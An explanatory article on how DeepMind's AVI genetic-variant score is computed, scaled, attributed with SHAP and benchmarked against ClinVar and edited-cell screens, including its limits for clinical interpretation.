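The AVI score is closest to deleteriousness, because its labels depend on natural selection. The score can differ widely from molecular effect size. The *APOL4* variant described earlier has a large predicted effect on RNA, but researchers must have compared many carriers to link it to lower expression, so it is probably too common for the proxy-impactful class. A variant with a small molecular effect on a vital gene could be much more harmful.

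Pathogenicity depends on information about people that the model does not have. A variant can be harmless in someone with one copy but cause disease in someone with two. Some pathogenic variants also make only a fraction of their carriers ill, and this fraction is called penetrance. Switzerland Omics stresses that the AVI score measures neither penetrance nor the probability that a variant is pathogenic. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use". If a patient with epilepsy has a high-scoring variant in a gene that affects only the kidneys, the score may be accurate even though the variant has nothing to do with the epilepsy.

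## How the score is calculated, read and broken down

The AVI model combines a variant's eighteen inputs into a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. DeepMind converts the raw score into a rank among all possible SNVs, and this rank is the AVI score that users normally see. DeepMind also publishes a breakdown of each raw score, showing how much each input raised or lowered it.

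### The formula

Sixteen of the inputs describe biology, and the other two mark insertions and deletions. According to Switzerland Omics, the model adds three terms:

raw score = variant-specific weighted sum + fixed weighted sum + indel adjustment

A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. With the sixteen biological features written as *x*₁ to *x*₁₆, the formula is:

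raw score = (Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*) + (Σ *gᵢxᵢ* + *c*) + *o*

The weights *g* and the constant *c* are the same for every variant, while the model calculates the weights *w* and the constant *b* separately for each one. The last term, *o*, is a small correction for insertions and deletions, and it does not affect comparisons between SNVs.

The variant-specific weights come from a small neural network called the encoder. It passes all eighteen inputs through two layers of 16 or 32 units. Each unit calculates its own weighted sum and applies a curved function, GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative values towards zero. Without GELU, the two layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The output of the second layer determines the sixteen weights and the constant *b*. The encoder is therefore a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights for another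 calculation.

This is a very small model. If both layers have the same number of units, it has roughly 900 or 2,200 adjustable numbers, depending on its size.

The hypernetwork produces only positive weights because its last step is either the exponential function, *eᶻ*, or softplus, log(1 + *eᶻ*). The two give similar results when *z* is negative (both about 0.13 at −2) but diverge quickly when *z* is positive. At 3, softplus gives about 3 and the exponential gives about 20, so a model with exponential weights can react much more strongly to an unusual variant.

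Even so, a larger predicted effect does not always mean a higher score. Switzerland Omics describes the constraint only for the variant-specific weights, so a fixed weight may be negative. Raising one feature can also make the encoder lower the other features' weights.

### Why the weights change from variant to variant

A predicted splicing change is more worrying at a position that has stayed the same across hundreds of species than at one that varies freely. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the importance of one feature depends on the value of another. A score with fixed weights could not reflect it, because a given change in splicing would add the same amount to every variant's score.

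Here is an invented model with two features, conservation and splicing, each either 0 or 1. The fixed constant is −1, and both fixed weights are 0.5. The variant-specific weight for conservation is always 0.5. The variant-specific weight for splicing is 0.5 at an unconserved position and 2.5 at a conserved one.

| Splicing change | Conserved position | Calculation | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
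| 1 | 0 | −1 + (0.5 + 0.5) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 + (0.5 + 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 + (0.5 + 2.5) + (0.5 + 0.5) | 3 |

The splicing change adds 1 at an unconserved position and 3 at a conserved one. Fixed weights could not produce this table, because weights that matched the first three rows would give 1 in the last row instead of 3.

An ordinary neural network could also learn the interaction. In the hybrid design, each score is still a sum of features times weights, which Switzerland Omics sees as the design's advantage because it keeps the score interpretable. But the weights can be misleading. In the last row of the table, splicing contributes 3 and conservation contributes 1, so splicing looks three times as important, but its weight is that large only because the position is conserved. DeepMind's published breakdown uses a different method that takes this into account.

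### Training and averaging six models

During training, a function called the sigmoid converts the raw score *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

This number, *p*, is the model's estimate of the probability that a variant belongs to the rare, "proxy-impactful" class. A penalty called binary cross-entropy measures the estimate's error. It is −log *p* if the variant is in the rare class and −log(1 − *p*) if it is in the common class. The AdamW algorithm then adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the average penalty.

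For example, a raw score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the variant is rare. The penalty is 0.13 if it is rare and 2.13 if it is common. A raw score of 5 gives a probability of 0.993, and the penalty for being wrong rises to about 5. Many harmless rare variants look just like common ones, so the model keeps its overall penalty lowest by giving such variants a raw score near zero, or a probability of about one half.

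DeepMind's researchers tried to keep the model from fitting quirks of the training data. At each training step, they switched off a random 40% of the encoder's units, a technique called dropout, so that the model could not depend too heavily on any one of them. They also added a very small penalty for large values inside the encoder.

DeepMind calculates the released score by averaging the raw scores of six models, without first converting them into probabilities. Its researchers chose the six from a larger set of models trained with different settings and different samples of the data. The six differ in the size of the encoder, in whether they use exponential or softplus weights, and in how they limit the constant *b*.

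This choice can change the ranking. The following example is invented and uses two models instead of six.

| Variant | Raw score, model 1 | Raw score, model 2 | Average raw score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Variant A ranks above B by average raw score but below it by average probability. The sigmoid compresses large scores into a narrow range just below 1, so even a very high raw score from model 2 can add little to A's average probability. Averaging raw scores preserves differences among the highest-scoring variants, which researchers look at most, but it also means that one model with an extreme output can move a variant far up the ranking.

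According to Switzerland Omics, the main download table gives the averaged raw score and the AVI score for each SNV, but not how far the six models disagreed. Agreement between them would be only modestly reassuring, since they all learned from the same inputs and the same kind of labels.

### From raw score to rank

A raw score of 2.5 means little by itself, because a user cannot tell whether that is high or low. DeepMind therefore ranks the raw scores of all possible SNVs and puts the ranks on a logarithmic scale. Switzerland Omics gives three points on the scale: an AVI score of 10 marks approximately the top 10% of SNVs, 20 the top 1% and 30 the top 0.1%. These values fit the formula:

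AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of possible SNVs with a raw score at least as high)

For an SNV in the top 1%, the share is 0.01. The logarithm of 0.01 is −2, so the AVI score is 20. With 9 billion possible SNVs, the scale is as follows.

| AVI score | Share scoring at least as high | Number of SNVs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9 billion |
| 3 | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 10 | 10% | 900 million |
| 20 | 1% | 90 million |
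| 30 | 0.1% | 9 million |
| 40 | 0.01% | 900,000 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 90,000 |

Half of all possible SNVs have an AVI score below about 3. Raising a cut-off by three points halves the number of SNVs above it, so a cut-off of 23 leaves about 45 million SNVs, compared with 90 million at 20. The highest-scoring SNV would score about 99.5 if there are no ties and DeepMind does not cap the scale.

The logarithm spreads out the top of the ranking. AVI scores of 20, 30 and 40 correspond to percentiles of 99, 99.9 and 99.99, which look almost the same even though each cut-off is ten times as strict as the one before.

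Converting to ranks discards the distances between raw scores. Two variants at AVI 20 and AVI 30 could have raw scores of 1.5 and 1.6 if many variants fall between those values, or 1.5 and 4 if the scores are more spread out. One-tenth as many SNVs score at least 30 as score at least 20, but this doesn't mean that a variant at 30 has ten times the impact of one at 20, or one and a half times. A researcher who wants to know how differently the model scored two variants needs to compare their raw scores.

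CADD, the older score for ranking variants, uses the same kind of scale. Ensembl's *Pathogenicity predictions*, the documentation of a widely used genome browser, describes CADD as a ranking with no default cut-off, but for convenience the browser's tables label scores above 30 "likely deleterious" and lower scores "likely benign". A score of 30 means the top 0.1% in both AVI and CADD, but a variant can rank near the top in one and far down in the other.

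Users may find AlphaGenome's own quantile scores while looking up a variant's AVI score, and could confuse the two. According to Google DeepMind's FAQs, the first AlphaGenome calibrated its quantile scores against common variants. Most common variants are harmless, so a variant with a larger predicted effect than 99% of them is not necessarily in the top 1% of all possible SNVs. AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores.

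### Why AVI 20 is not a 99% chance of disease

An AVI score of 20 does not mean that a variant has a 99% chance of being harmful, though people who work with DNA data may read it that way. The score uses a Phred scale, named after a program that estimated the quality of DNA sequencing. In sequencing, the same formula converts the probability of an error into a quality score, so a letter with a quality of 20 has a 1% chance of being wrong.

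The AVI formula uses a rank where the sequencing formula uses a probability, so the score shows only where a variant stands in the ranking. If DeepMind replaced every raw score with a random number and ranked the results, 90 million SNVs would still have an AVI score of 20 or more, but the score would contain no information about disease. That number would also be the same if no variant in the genome caused disease, or if half of them did. Judging whether the ranking is any good requires tests on variants whose effects are known.

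If the AVI ranking is good, disease-causing variants will be more common at AVI 30 than at AVI 10, but how common they are also depends on which variants the researcher is looking at. The score is therefore not a probability of causing disease, although Zitnik Lab's software guide makes that mistake easy by calling it a "pathogenicity-style number".

Suppose that 60 of a patient's candidate variants have an AVI score of 20 or more, and that there is an 80% chance that the one variant causing the disease is among them. Without other evidence, the average chance for each of the 60 is:

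0.8 / 60 ≈ 1.3%

Now suppose only two of the 60 variants affect genes known to cause this patient's symptoms. If the researcher is sure the cause lies in one of those genes, the average chance that each of the two is the cause rises to 40%. Their AVI scores stay the same, because the extra information comes from the patient and from what is known about the genes.

AlphaMissense's developers used variants from ClinVar to rescale its raw output to a probability between 0 and 1, as EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense* explains. About eight in ten variants with a score of 0.8 are likely to be pathogenic. Variants above 0.564 count as likely pathogenic, those below 0.34 as likely benign, and those in between as uncertain.

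AVI scores have not gone through a step like this. Even AlphaMissense's figure of eight in ten depends on the mix of variants in ClinVar, and would be lower in a list with a smaller share of harmful variants. If a missense variant has an AlphaMissense score of 0.8 and an AVI score of 25, a researcher should not average them or treat one as a correction of the other, because the two scores measure different things. They are also not independent, because AlphaMissense is one of the AVI model's inputs.

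Applying the sigmoid to the published raw score would give a number between 0 and 1. That number would estimate how likely a variant is to be rare in a training set that DeepMind balanced between rare and common variants, so it is not a calibrated probability of disease.

### One person's variants

A typical person's DNA differs from the reference genome at 4 to 5 million places. These differences amount to about one in 2,000 of the possible SNVs, and natural selection and uneven mutation rates make them far from a random sample. The score cutoff for the top 1% of possible SNVs is therefore unlikely to mark the top 1% of any one person's variants.

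The scale gives the number of variants that will pass a cut-off out of all 9 billion possible SNVs. A guide published by the website Agentpedia on the Atlas's launch day wrongly says that clinicians who choose a cut-off can also tell in advance about how many of a patient's variants will pass it. If a person's 4.5 million variants followed the same distribution as all possible SNVs, 45,000 of them would score 20 or more. The real number should be lower if the AVI score works, because harmful variants are less likely to survive in the population.

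In the table below, the first row follows from the definition of the scale and the others are invented.

| Group of variants | Size of the group | Number with AVI of 20 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible SNVs | 9 billion | 90 million | 1% |
| One person's variants | 4.5 million | 18,000 | 0.4% |
| That person's rare variants | 50,000 | 400 | 0.8% |
| Rare variants in or near genes linked to the disease | 500 | 6 | 1.2% |

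The same variant, with an AVI score of exactly 20, would be in the top 1% of possible SNVs, the top 0.4% of this person's variants and the top 1.2% of the final list, where it would rank sixth out of 500. That rank is more useful than the percentages to a researcher choosing what to test. A laboratory has to apply a cut-off to real genomes to find out how many variants it leaves in a typical one.

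The mix of coding and non-coding DNA similarly affects what a score means. Roughly 180 million of the possible SNVs are in coding DNA. If a third of them scored 20 or more, they would fill 60 million of the 90 million places in the top 1%, leaving 30 million for the 8.8 billion non-coding SNVs. A non-coding variant with an AVI score of 20 would then be in the top 0.34% of non-coding SNVs. A single cut-off can therefore be stricter for non-coding variants, which researchers understand least. Someone who studies only regulatory DNA may do better to rank non-coding variants separately.

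### How feature attributions divide a score

Two variants can have the same AVI score for different reasons, so DeepMind publishes feature attributions, which show how much of the raw score is credited to each input. The attributions for all SNVs fill a 283.9-gigabyte file, more than three times the size of the table of scores.

DeepMind calculates them with a method called SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. In this case, the team members are the eighteen inputs and the winnings are the difference between a variant's raw score and a baseline:

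raw score = baseline + attribution 1 + attribution 2 + … + attribution 18

The baseline is usually the model's average output for a background set of variants. It represents the score expected without any information about the variant being scored. Starting from this baseline, inputs with positive attributions raise the score and those with negative attributions lower it.

The two-feature model from earlier shows how the method handles interactions. Take the variant with a splicing change at a conserved position, which has a raw score of 3. For simplicity, let the baseline be −1, the score of a variant with neither feature. There are two orders in which to add the features:

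- Splicing first: the score rises from −1 to 0, so splicing adds 1. Conservation then raises it from 0 to 3 and adds 3.
- Conservation first: the score rises from −1 to 0, so conservation adds 1. Splicing then raises it from 0 to 3 and adds 3.

A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which here is 2 for each feature. The total is right, since −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. The raw weights gave splicing three times as much credit as conservation, but SHAP divides the credit equally because neither feature could have produced the high score alone. Eighteen inputs can be known or unknown in 262,144 combinations, so programs often use shortcuts or estimate the average from a sample.

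The next example is also invented. It shows a non-coding SNV near the edge of an exon.

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.40 |
| Splicing | +1.90 |
| Conservation (two measures) | +0.75 |
| RNA-seq | +0.35 |
| Chromatin accessibility (DNase-seq and ATAC-seq) | +0.10 |
| Transcription-factor binding | −0.05 |
| AlphaMissense | −0.05 |
| The ten other inputs | −0.10 |
| **Raw score** | **2.50** |

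Predicted splicing effects are the main reason for this variant's high score, and conservation also contributes, so a researcher would look at splicing first. AlphaMissense has a small negative value even though it does not score non-coding variants. This can happen because the background set includes some missense variants with high AlphaMissense scores, so lacking such a score puts this variant slightly below the average.

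Suppose a raw score of 2.50 corresponds to an AVI score of 24. The attributions add up to the raw score, not to 24. Without the 1.90 for splicing, the total would be 0.60, but the user would need the full ranking to convert that to an AVI score. Percentages can also mislead. Splicing accounts for 76% of the raw score but only 66% of the rise from the baseline, and one input can account for more than 100% when large positive and negative attributions cancel out.

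A feature's attribution depends on the background set used as the baseline. Suppose a conservation measure has a weight of 1 and does not interact with other features, and a variant has a value of 0.8 for it. If the background average is 0.1, as it might be for the whole genome, the attribution is +0.7. If the background consists of coding variants with an average of 0.7, the attribution is +0.1, although the variant's raw score is the same. A small attribution can therefore mean that the variant's value is close to the background average, even if the model gives the feature a large weight.

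### What attributions cannot show

An attribution measures an input's effect on the score, which also depends on the other inputs. In the two-feature model, the same splicing change gets an attribution of 1 at an unconserved position and 2 at a conserved one. To compare the predicted splicing effects of two variants, researchers therefore need the splicing scores themselves. In its launch announcement, Google DeepMind describes the attributions as highlighting which molecular processes a variant is predicted to disrupt most, which is a useful first approximation.

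Attributions are least reliable when inputs tend to rise and fall together. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure open DNA, so AlphaGenome's predictions for them should usually be similar. If two inputs were exact copies, training could produce a weight of 1 for each, or 2 for one and 0 for the other, and the model's scores would be the same. But for a variant with a value of 0.6 on both inputs and a baseline of zero, the attributions would be 0.6 and 0.6 with the first set of weights and 1.2 and 0 with the second. That difference would come from chance in training rather than from the variant.

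Splitting the credit can also hide the most important feature. If DNase-seq and ATAC-seq get 0.6 each and one conservation measure gets 0.8, conservation ranks first, although open DNA accounts for 1.2 in total. Adding up related attributions before comparing them solves this problem, and this is valid because the attributions are additive.

Correlations between different kinds of input are harder to correct for. A variant that stops a transcription factor from attaching may also close the surrounding DNA, change the histone marks and reduce the gene's expression. The attributions will spread the credit over several of these features without showing which change came first. Conservation makes this worse. Evolution tends to preserve splice sites and other working parts of the genome, so part of the credit for a damaged splice site may go to conservation.

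Many SHAP programs also fill in unknown inputs as if they were independent. They may run the model on a variant with a huge effect on DNase-seq and none on ATAC-seq, a combination that hardly ever occurs. The model has had little training on such cases, but its scores for them still affect the attributions.

A large attribution to splicing does not prove that a variant causes a splicing defect. It means that AlphaGenome's splicing prediction raised the AVI score, and that prediction may be wrong. If AlphaGenome predicts a new splice site that cells never use, the attribution would be correct even though the variant has no effect on splicing.

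The splicing scores have no sign, so the attribution does not show whether a variant creates a splice site or weakens one. It also does not show which tissue is affected. Even a correctly predicted change in splicing may not cause disease. For example, a variant might make a fifth of a gene's RNA unusable in the liver, while the remaining four-fifths is enough for the cells to work normally.

A small attribution does not rule out a splicing defect. AlphaGenome may have failed to predict it, or much of the attribution may have been assigned to correlated inputs. To check for a splicing change, researchers need to examine RNA from cells that carry the variant, preferably from the tissue affected by the disease.

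## How well the score ranks known and measured variants

Google DeepMind's researchers checked the AVI ranking mainly against clinical experts' judgements about variants and measurements of what happens to cells after a variant is edited into their DNA. In their preprint's abstract, they call the results state of the art and report better ranking of harmful non-coding variants. The published figures mostly support this, but the size of the improvement depends on which tools AVI is compared with and how independent the clinical judgements are.

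### Precision, recall and AUPRC

The clinical judgements come from ClinVar. To test a score against them, researchers usually treat "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" variants as true cases and "benign" and "likely benign" ones as harmless. They leave out variants whose significance is uncertain or disputed, as *cPRIME enables endogenous mapping of genetic variant effects at RNA level* did. A good score should rank the true cases near the top.

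Precision and recall measure how well a cut-off works. Precision is the share of variants above the cut-off that are true cases, and recall is the share of all true cases that are above it. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision, so neither figure means much alone. Gayoso and colleagues, for example, report that at a fixed precision of 90%, AlphaGenome 2 doubled the recall of variants that change gene expression in particular cell types.

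AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises all possible cut-offs in one number. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each true case in the ranking. If a tool ranks ten variants and the three pathogenic ones come first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average about 0.72. If a second test had ten times as many benign variants, spread through the ranking in the same way, the pathogenic ones would come 1st, 12th and 33rd, and the average would fall to about 0.42.

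| Pathogenic variant | Precision with 7 benign variants | Precision with 70 benign variants |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 1 = 100% | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| Second | 2 of 3 = 67% | 2 of 12 = 17% |
| Third | 3 of 6 = 50% | 3 of 33 = 9% |
| **AUPRC** | **0.72** | **0.42** |

The tool performs equally well in both tests, ranking a randomly chosen pathogenic variant above a randomly chosen benign one 81% of the time. This probability is another common measure, AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC falls only because the share of pathogenic variants drops from 30% to 4%. In a large test, a random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to that share, so an AUPRC of 0.50 is excellent if 2% of the variants are pathogenic but no better than guessing if half are.

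### The ClinVar results

The table shows Google DeepMind's AUPRC figures for SNVs in ClinVar, as Agentpedia reported them in its launch-day guide to the Atlas. Introns are the segments the cell cuts out of the RNA. The untranslated regions (UTRs) are the parts at each end of the finished RNA that the cell does not translate into protein.

| Class of variant | AVI | Next best or better tool | Tool |
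|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
| Synonymous (protein unchanged) | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD v1.7 |
| 3′ UTR (after the protein-coding part) | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| 5′ UTR (before the protein-coding part) | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

GPN-Star is a newer model in the same family as GPN-MSA that also accounts for how the species in its alignment are related. The V version uses vertebrates and the M version uses mammals.

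The figures in a row are comparable because both tools ranked the same variants. Comparing figures down a column is risky. AVI may look worse on 5′ UTR variants than on intronic ones partly because a smaller share of the 5′ UTR variants are pathogenic. Agentpedia gives neither that share nor the number of variants in each class.

The tests outside coding DNA probably include few pathogenic variants. Judging from Nazaretyan and colleagues' figures, ClinVar had only about 7,800 pathogenic variants outside both coding DNA and the main splice sites. These include indels and are spread across introns, both UTRs and other noncoding regions, so each UTR test may use a few hundred pathogenic variants or fewer.

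Small tests give imprecise results. Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity*, tested AlphaGenome's splicing predictions on 36 pathogenic and 103 benign variants and found an AUPRC of 0.881 (95% confidence interval 0.795 to 0.957). If the 5′ UTR test is similarly small, the difference between 0.26 and 0.27 could easily be due to chance. The differences of 0.2 or more in the other non-coding and synonymous rows are much less likely to be.

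### Why the gains are largest outside protein-altering variants

Older tools were already good at ranking protein-altering variants. GPN-Star-V scored 0.86 out of a possible 1, and AVI scored 0.04 higher, closing 29% of the remaining gap. AVI closed a similar share of the gap for synonymous variants (34%), but a larger share for intronic variants (57%).

Agentpedia's explanation is that AlphaMissense and conservation already provided most of the information about protein-altering variants. AlphaGenome adds less in this class because it does not predict whether a changed protein works. The class may also contain easy cases. The cPRIME team removed variants that create an early stop signal from its own ClinVar test, because their harm is usually well established and including them would inflate the result. AVI has an input that marks these variants. If DeepMind kept them in its test, part of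 the 0.90 comes from variants a geneticist could interpret without a model.

A harmful synonymous variant usually acts through the RNA, often by disturbing splicing. AlphaMissense scores only missense variants, so it doesn't help rank these. CADD's second place is consistent with this, since recent versions of CADD use splicing predictions as inputs. The 3′ UTR contains the signals for polyadenylation, which one of AVI's ten AlphaGenome features covers. A variant in the 5′ UTR can change how efficiently the cell translates the RNA, but none of AVI's eighteen inputs measures that directly.

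The intronic result needs careful interpretation because AVI's margin of 0.32 is over GPN-Star-V, which was trained on evolutionary data and not designed to predict splicing. Specialist splicing tools such as SpliceAI would be harder to beat. Shitik and colleagues show how much harder in a study of variants more than 50 letters from the nearest exon, in genes that cause inherited blindness.

| Tool | Type | AUROC | AUPRC |
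|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Splicing | 0.917 | 0.880 |
| Pangolin | Splicing | 0.916 | 0.891 |
| AlphaGenome, merged splicing score | Splicing | 0.902 | 0.881 |
| CADD | General harm | 0.657 | 0.542 |
| GPN-Star | Evolution | 0.554 | 0.326 |
| GERP | Conservation | 0.559 | 0.267 |

About 26% of the variants in this test were pathogenic, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.26, and GPN-Star did only a little better. The three best splicing tools were statistically indistinguishable. The benign variants were typically closer to an exon than the pathogenic ones, but the tools ranked in the same order when Shitik and colleagues repeated the test with benign variants at matching distances.

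The merged splicing score in this table uses the same formula as the Atlas's splicing score, which is probably AVI's splicing input. Much of AVI's lead on intronic variants could therefore come from having any good splicing prediction. A researcher who already uses SpliceAI on introns would probably see a smaller improvement than the increase from 0.44 to 0.76 suggests. AVI still has the advantage of scoring intronic variants on the same scale as all the others.

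### Easy differences within a class

A test can also overstate a tool's accuracy by mixing groups of variants with very different shares of true cases. Lu, Lin and Brandes evaluated large AI models and concluded that such mixing had inflated the models' reported accuracy (*Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, 2026).

An invented example with introns shows how this happens. Suppose 500 of 1,000 variants close to a splice site are pathogenic, but only 20 of 1,000 variants deep inside introns are. A score that ranks every variant near a splice site above every deep one, but orders variants at random within each group, would have an AUPRC of about 0.49. That is nearly twice the 0.26 expected from guessing, although the score could not help anyone choose between two variants in the same group.

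DeepMind's separate figures for each class remove the largest differences of this kind, such as the one between protein-altering and intronic variants, but smaller ones remain. For example, pathogenic intronic variants in ClinVar are probably concentrated near exons, where clinical laboratories have looked hardest. Leifheit, Kircher and Schubach (2026) note in *CADD-ThresholdApp* that the distribution of CADD scores also varies from gene to gene, which makes it hard to choose a single cut-off. When a test pools many genes, a tool can do better by scoring everything in well-conserved disease genes highly, but this doesn't help a geneticist compare variants within one gene.

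### How independent ClinVar is

Clinical experts use some of the same data as prediction tools when they judge variants. They check how common a variant is in gnomAD, look at conservation, and often consider earlier computer predictions. AVI learned from gnomAD frequencies and takes conservation and AlphaMissense as inputs. If the experts and the model rely on the same evidence, they will tend to agree even where it is misleading. Switzerland Omics raises this objection and adds that some circularity may remain even after researchers remove variants that appear in both the training data and the test.

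Removing the shared variants prevents the model from using memorized answers, but it does not change how the experts classified the variants. Frequency is the biggest concern, since experts often classify a variant as benign because it is common. For example, all 103 benign variants in Shitik and colleagues' test had a frequency above 1%.

Suppose a ClinVar test contains 100 pathogenic variants, all rare, and 400 benign ones, of which 360 are common and 40 are rare. A tool that recognises rare variants perfectly but can't predict harm would rank the 140 rare variants first, in random order. Its AUPRC would be about 0.71, compared with 0.20 for random ranking. If the 360 common benign variants were removed from the test, random ranking would also score about 0.71, and the tool would do no better than chance.

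AVI does not use a variant's own frequency as an input, and it was trained on matched sets of rare and common SNVs. It was also not trained on ClinVar's classifications, which Agentpedia counts in its favour. A model trained on those classifications could have learned the experts' biases, such as their tendency to find pathogenic variants in well-studied genes. AVI had to apply what it learned from frequencies to a different question, whether a variant is pathogenic.

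The objection also does not explain the results very well. CADD and GPN-Star draw heavily on conservation too, so agreement between experts' classifications and conservation should help all three scores. AVI's lead is largest for introns, synonymous variants and 3′ UTRs, where its distinctive inputs are AlphaGenome's predictions. But of the three, only AVI was trained on variant frequencies in living people, so frequency could still account for part of its lead. Testing AVI on benign variants as rare as the pathogenic ones would show how much.

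ClinVar tests also leave out the difficult cases. *Saturation Genome Editing reveals the functional impact of RAD51D and XRCC2 variants* (Casadei, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ClinVar variants in those two cancer-risk genes are of uncertain significance. These are the variants laboratories need help with, but a test built on settled classifications gives no direct information about them.

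### Finding the cause of one patient's disease

A rare-disease test is closer to how geneticists would use the score. Researchers take a patient whose diagnosis is known, rank all the patient's candidate variants without using the diagnosis, and record the rank of the variant that causes the disease. They repeat this for many patients and report how often the causal variant ranked first, in the top 10, or in the top 50.

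In its launch announcement, Google DeepMind describes AVI as "best-in-class" across many pathogenicity and rare-disease benchmarks, without giving figures. Any such figure depends on how many candidate variants the researchers started with. With 5,000 candidates, a random ranking would put the disease-causing variant in the top 50 for 1% of patients. If the researchers first cut the list to 200 by removing common variants and irrelevant genes, a random ranking would do so for 25%.

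A tool's success rate also depends on what other evidence it uses. *aiDIVA* describes a test on 3,041 solved cases in which one model ranked about 90% of causal variants first. That model uses evidence from clinical databases, and its developers expect this performance only when at least one database already lists the variant. AVI uses neither these records nor the patient's symptoms, so its success rate should be much lower than that of a complete diagnostic system. A fair test would compare AVI with other scores that use only sequence and annotation, or compare a diagnostic system's results with and without AVI. Solved cases also over-represent the types of variant that existing methods can find.

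A tool that scores well on a benchmark can still give a geneticist a long list of candidate variants. In Shitik and colleagues' test, lowering SpliceAI's cut-off from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the number of pathogenic variants detected from 24 to 28 out of 35. Only 1.3% of common intronic variants in four of the genes passed the lower cut-off. But when the researchers looked at rare variants in 214 eye-disease genes across 50 whole genomes, the lower cut-off raised the average number of candidates per genome from 8 to 85. If one of those 85 is the cause, the precision is about 1%, even though SpliceAI had an AUPRC of 0.88 in the benchmark. The benchmark had about three benign variants for every pathogenic one, and a real genome has far more.

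### Tests against edited cells

Saturation genome editing provides evidence that does not depend on clinical judgement. Researchers choose a gene that a type of cell needs to grow. They edit the cells to make nearly every possible single-letter change in part of that gene, with one change per cell. As the cells multiply, those with a damaging change die or grow slowly, so that change becomes rarer. Researchers sequence the cells at the start and again later to give each variant a fitness score.

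Measured variant effects can agree very closely with reliable clinical classifications. Casadei and colleagues measured how 5,412 variants in *RAD51D* and 3,743 in *XRCC2* affect cell fitness. The fitness scores separated known pathogenic from known benign variants almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.994 for *RAD51D* and 1.000 for *XRCC2*. The scores also cover thousands of variants that clinicians have been unable to classify.

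DeepMind's researchers compared AVI and other tools with ten screens of this kind that they had not used to build the score. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's positions in the two rankings. Suppose a score ranks five variants correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four variants are then each one place off, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

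According to Switzerland Omics, AVI had the highest correlation in eight of the ten screens. If the screens are independent, AVI would win at least eight by chance about 5% of the time against one equally good rival, and far less often against several. Switzerland Omics does not give the correlations, and the number of wins does not show how accurate AVI is, since a tool can win a screen with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.44 or 0.70 against 0.40.

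These results answer an important part of the circularity objection. The screens measure cell growth, which does not depend on what gnomAD or ClinVar contains, so shared evidence cannot produce the agreement. Each screen also covers a single gene, so a tool cannot improve its result by scoring some genes higher than others. It can still benefit from easy differences within the gene, for example by ranking all early stop signals above all synonymous changes.

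The screens are less useful for judging AVI in most non-coding DNA because they typically cover exons and the nearby ends of introns, in genes whose loss affects the growth of cells in a dish. They would miss an enhancer that is active only in the developing limb. So the screens mainly support AVI's ranking of protein and splicing damage, while most of the evidence for UTRs comes from ClinVar. DeepMind's splicing experiment on the gene *DNM1* also supports AlphaGenome's splicing predictions, but only for a short stretch of one gene.

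### Missing comparisons and outside tests

It is hard to tell how much of AVI's success comes from AlphaGenome, because neither DeepMind's announcement nor Agentpedia's guide reports an ablation for AVI. In an ablation, the usual test, researchers retrain a model without some of its inputs and measure how much worse it gets. Removing the ten AlphaGenome features would show what they add to conservation and the protein inputs. Removing conservation would be just as informative. For Shitik and colleagues' deep intronic variants, conservation was almost useless and splicing predictions worked well, so a score that combines the two could perform worse on them than the splicing prediction alone.

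No one outside DeepMind's collaboration appears to have published an accuracy test of AVI by early December 2026. Shitik and colleagues published an independent study in November, but it tested AlphaGenome's splicing score rather than AVI. Switzerland Omics would like to see a large test on variants of uncertain significance, with the variants chosen and the predictions fixed before anyone makes the measurements. That design would avoid circularity and the bias towards settled cases.

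Some outside groups have started to look up AVI scores. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) used the Atlas to check its own analysis of rs6983267, an SNV on chromosome 8. It reports an AVI score of 0.570 and interprets this as "high predicted regulatory impact". If 0.570 is the rank-based score, the predicted impact is low, because about 88% of all possible SNVs score at least as high. If it is the raw score, calling it high requires knowing where it falls in the full ranking.

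## Which effects the score can miss

AlphaGenome supplies ten of the AVI model's eighteen inputs. If it fails to predict that a variant weakens an enhancer, those ten inputs are similar to those for a harmless variant. The AVI model doesn't take DNA sequence as input, so it can't use the sequence to detect the mistake. The variant can rank highly only if some other input raises its score.

AlphaMissense and the protein flags do not depend on AlphaGenome, so they can help the score detect effects in coding DNA that AlphaGenome misses. Outside coding DNA, only the two conservation measures are independent of AlphaGenome. They should help with enhancers that many mammals share, but much less with regulatory DNA that evolved recently.

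One AlphaGenome prediction can also partly make up for an error in another. If the model correctly predicts that a variant closes an enhancer, the accessibility inputs reflect that change even when the model fails to predict the effect on a distant gene's RNA.

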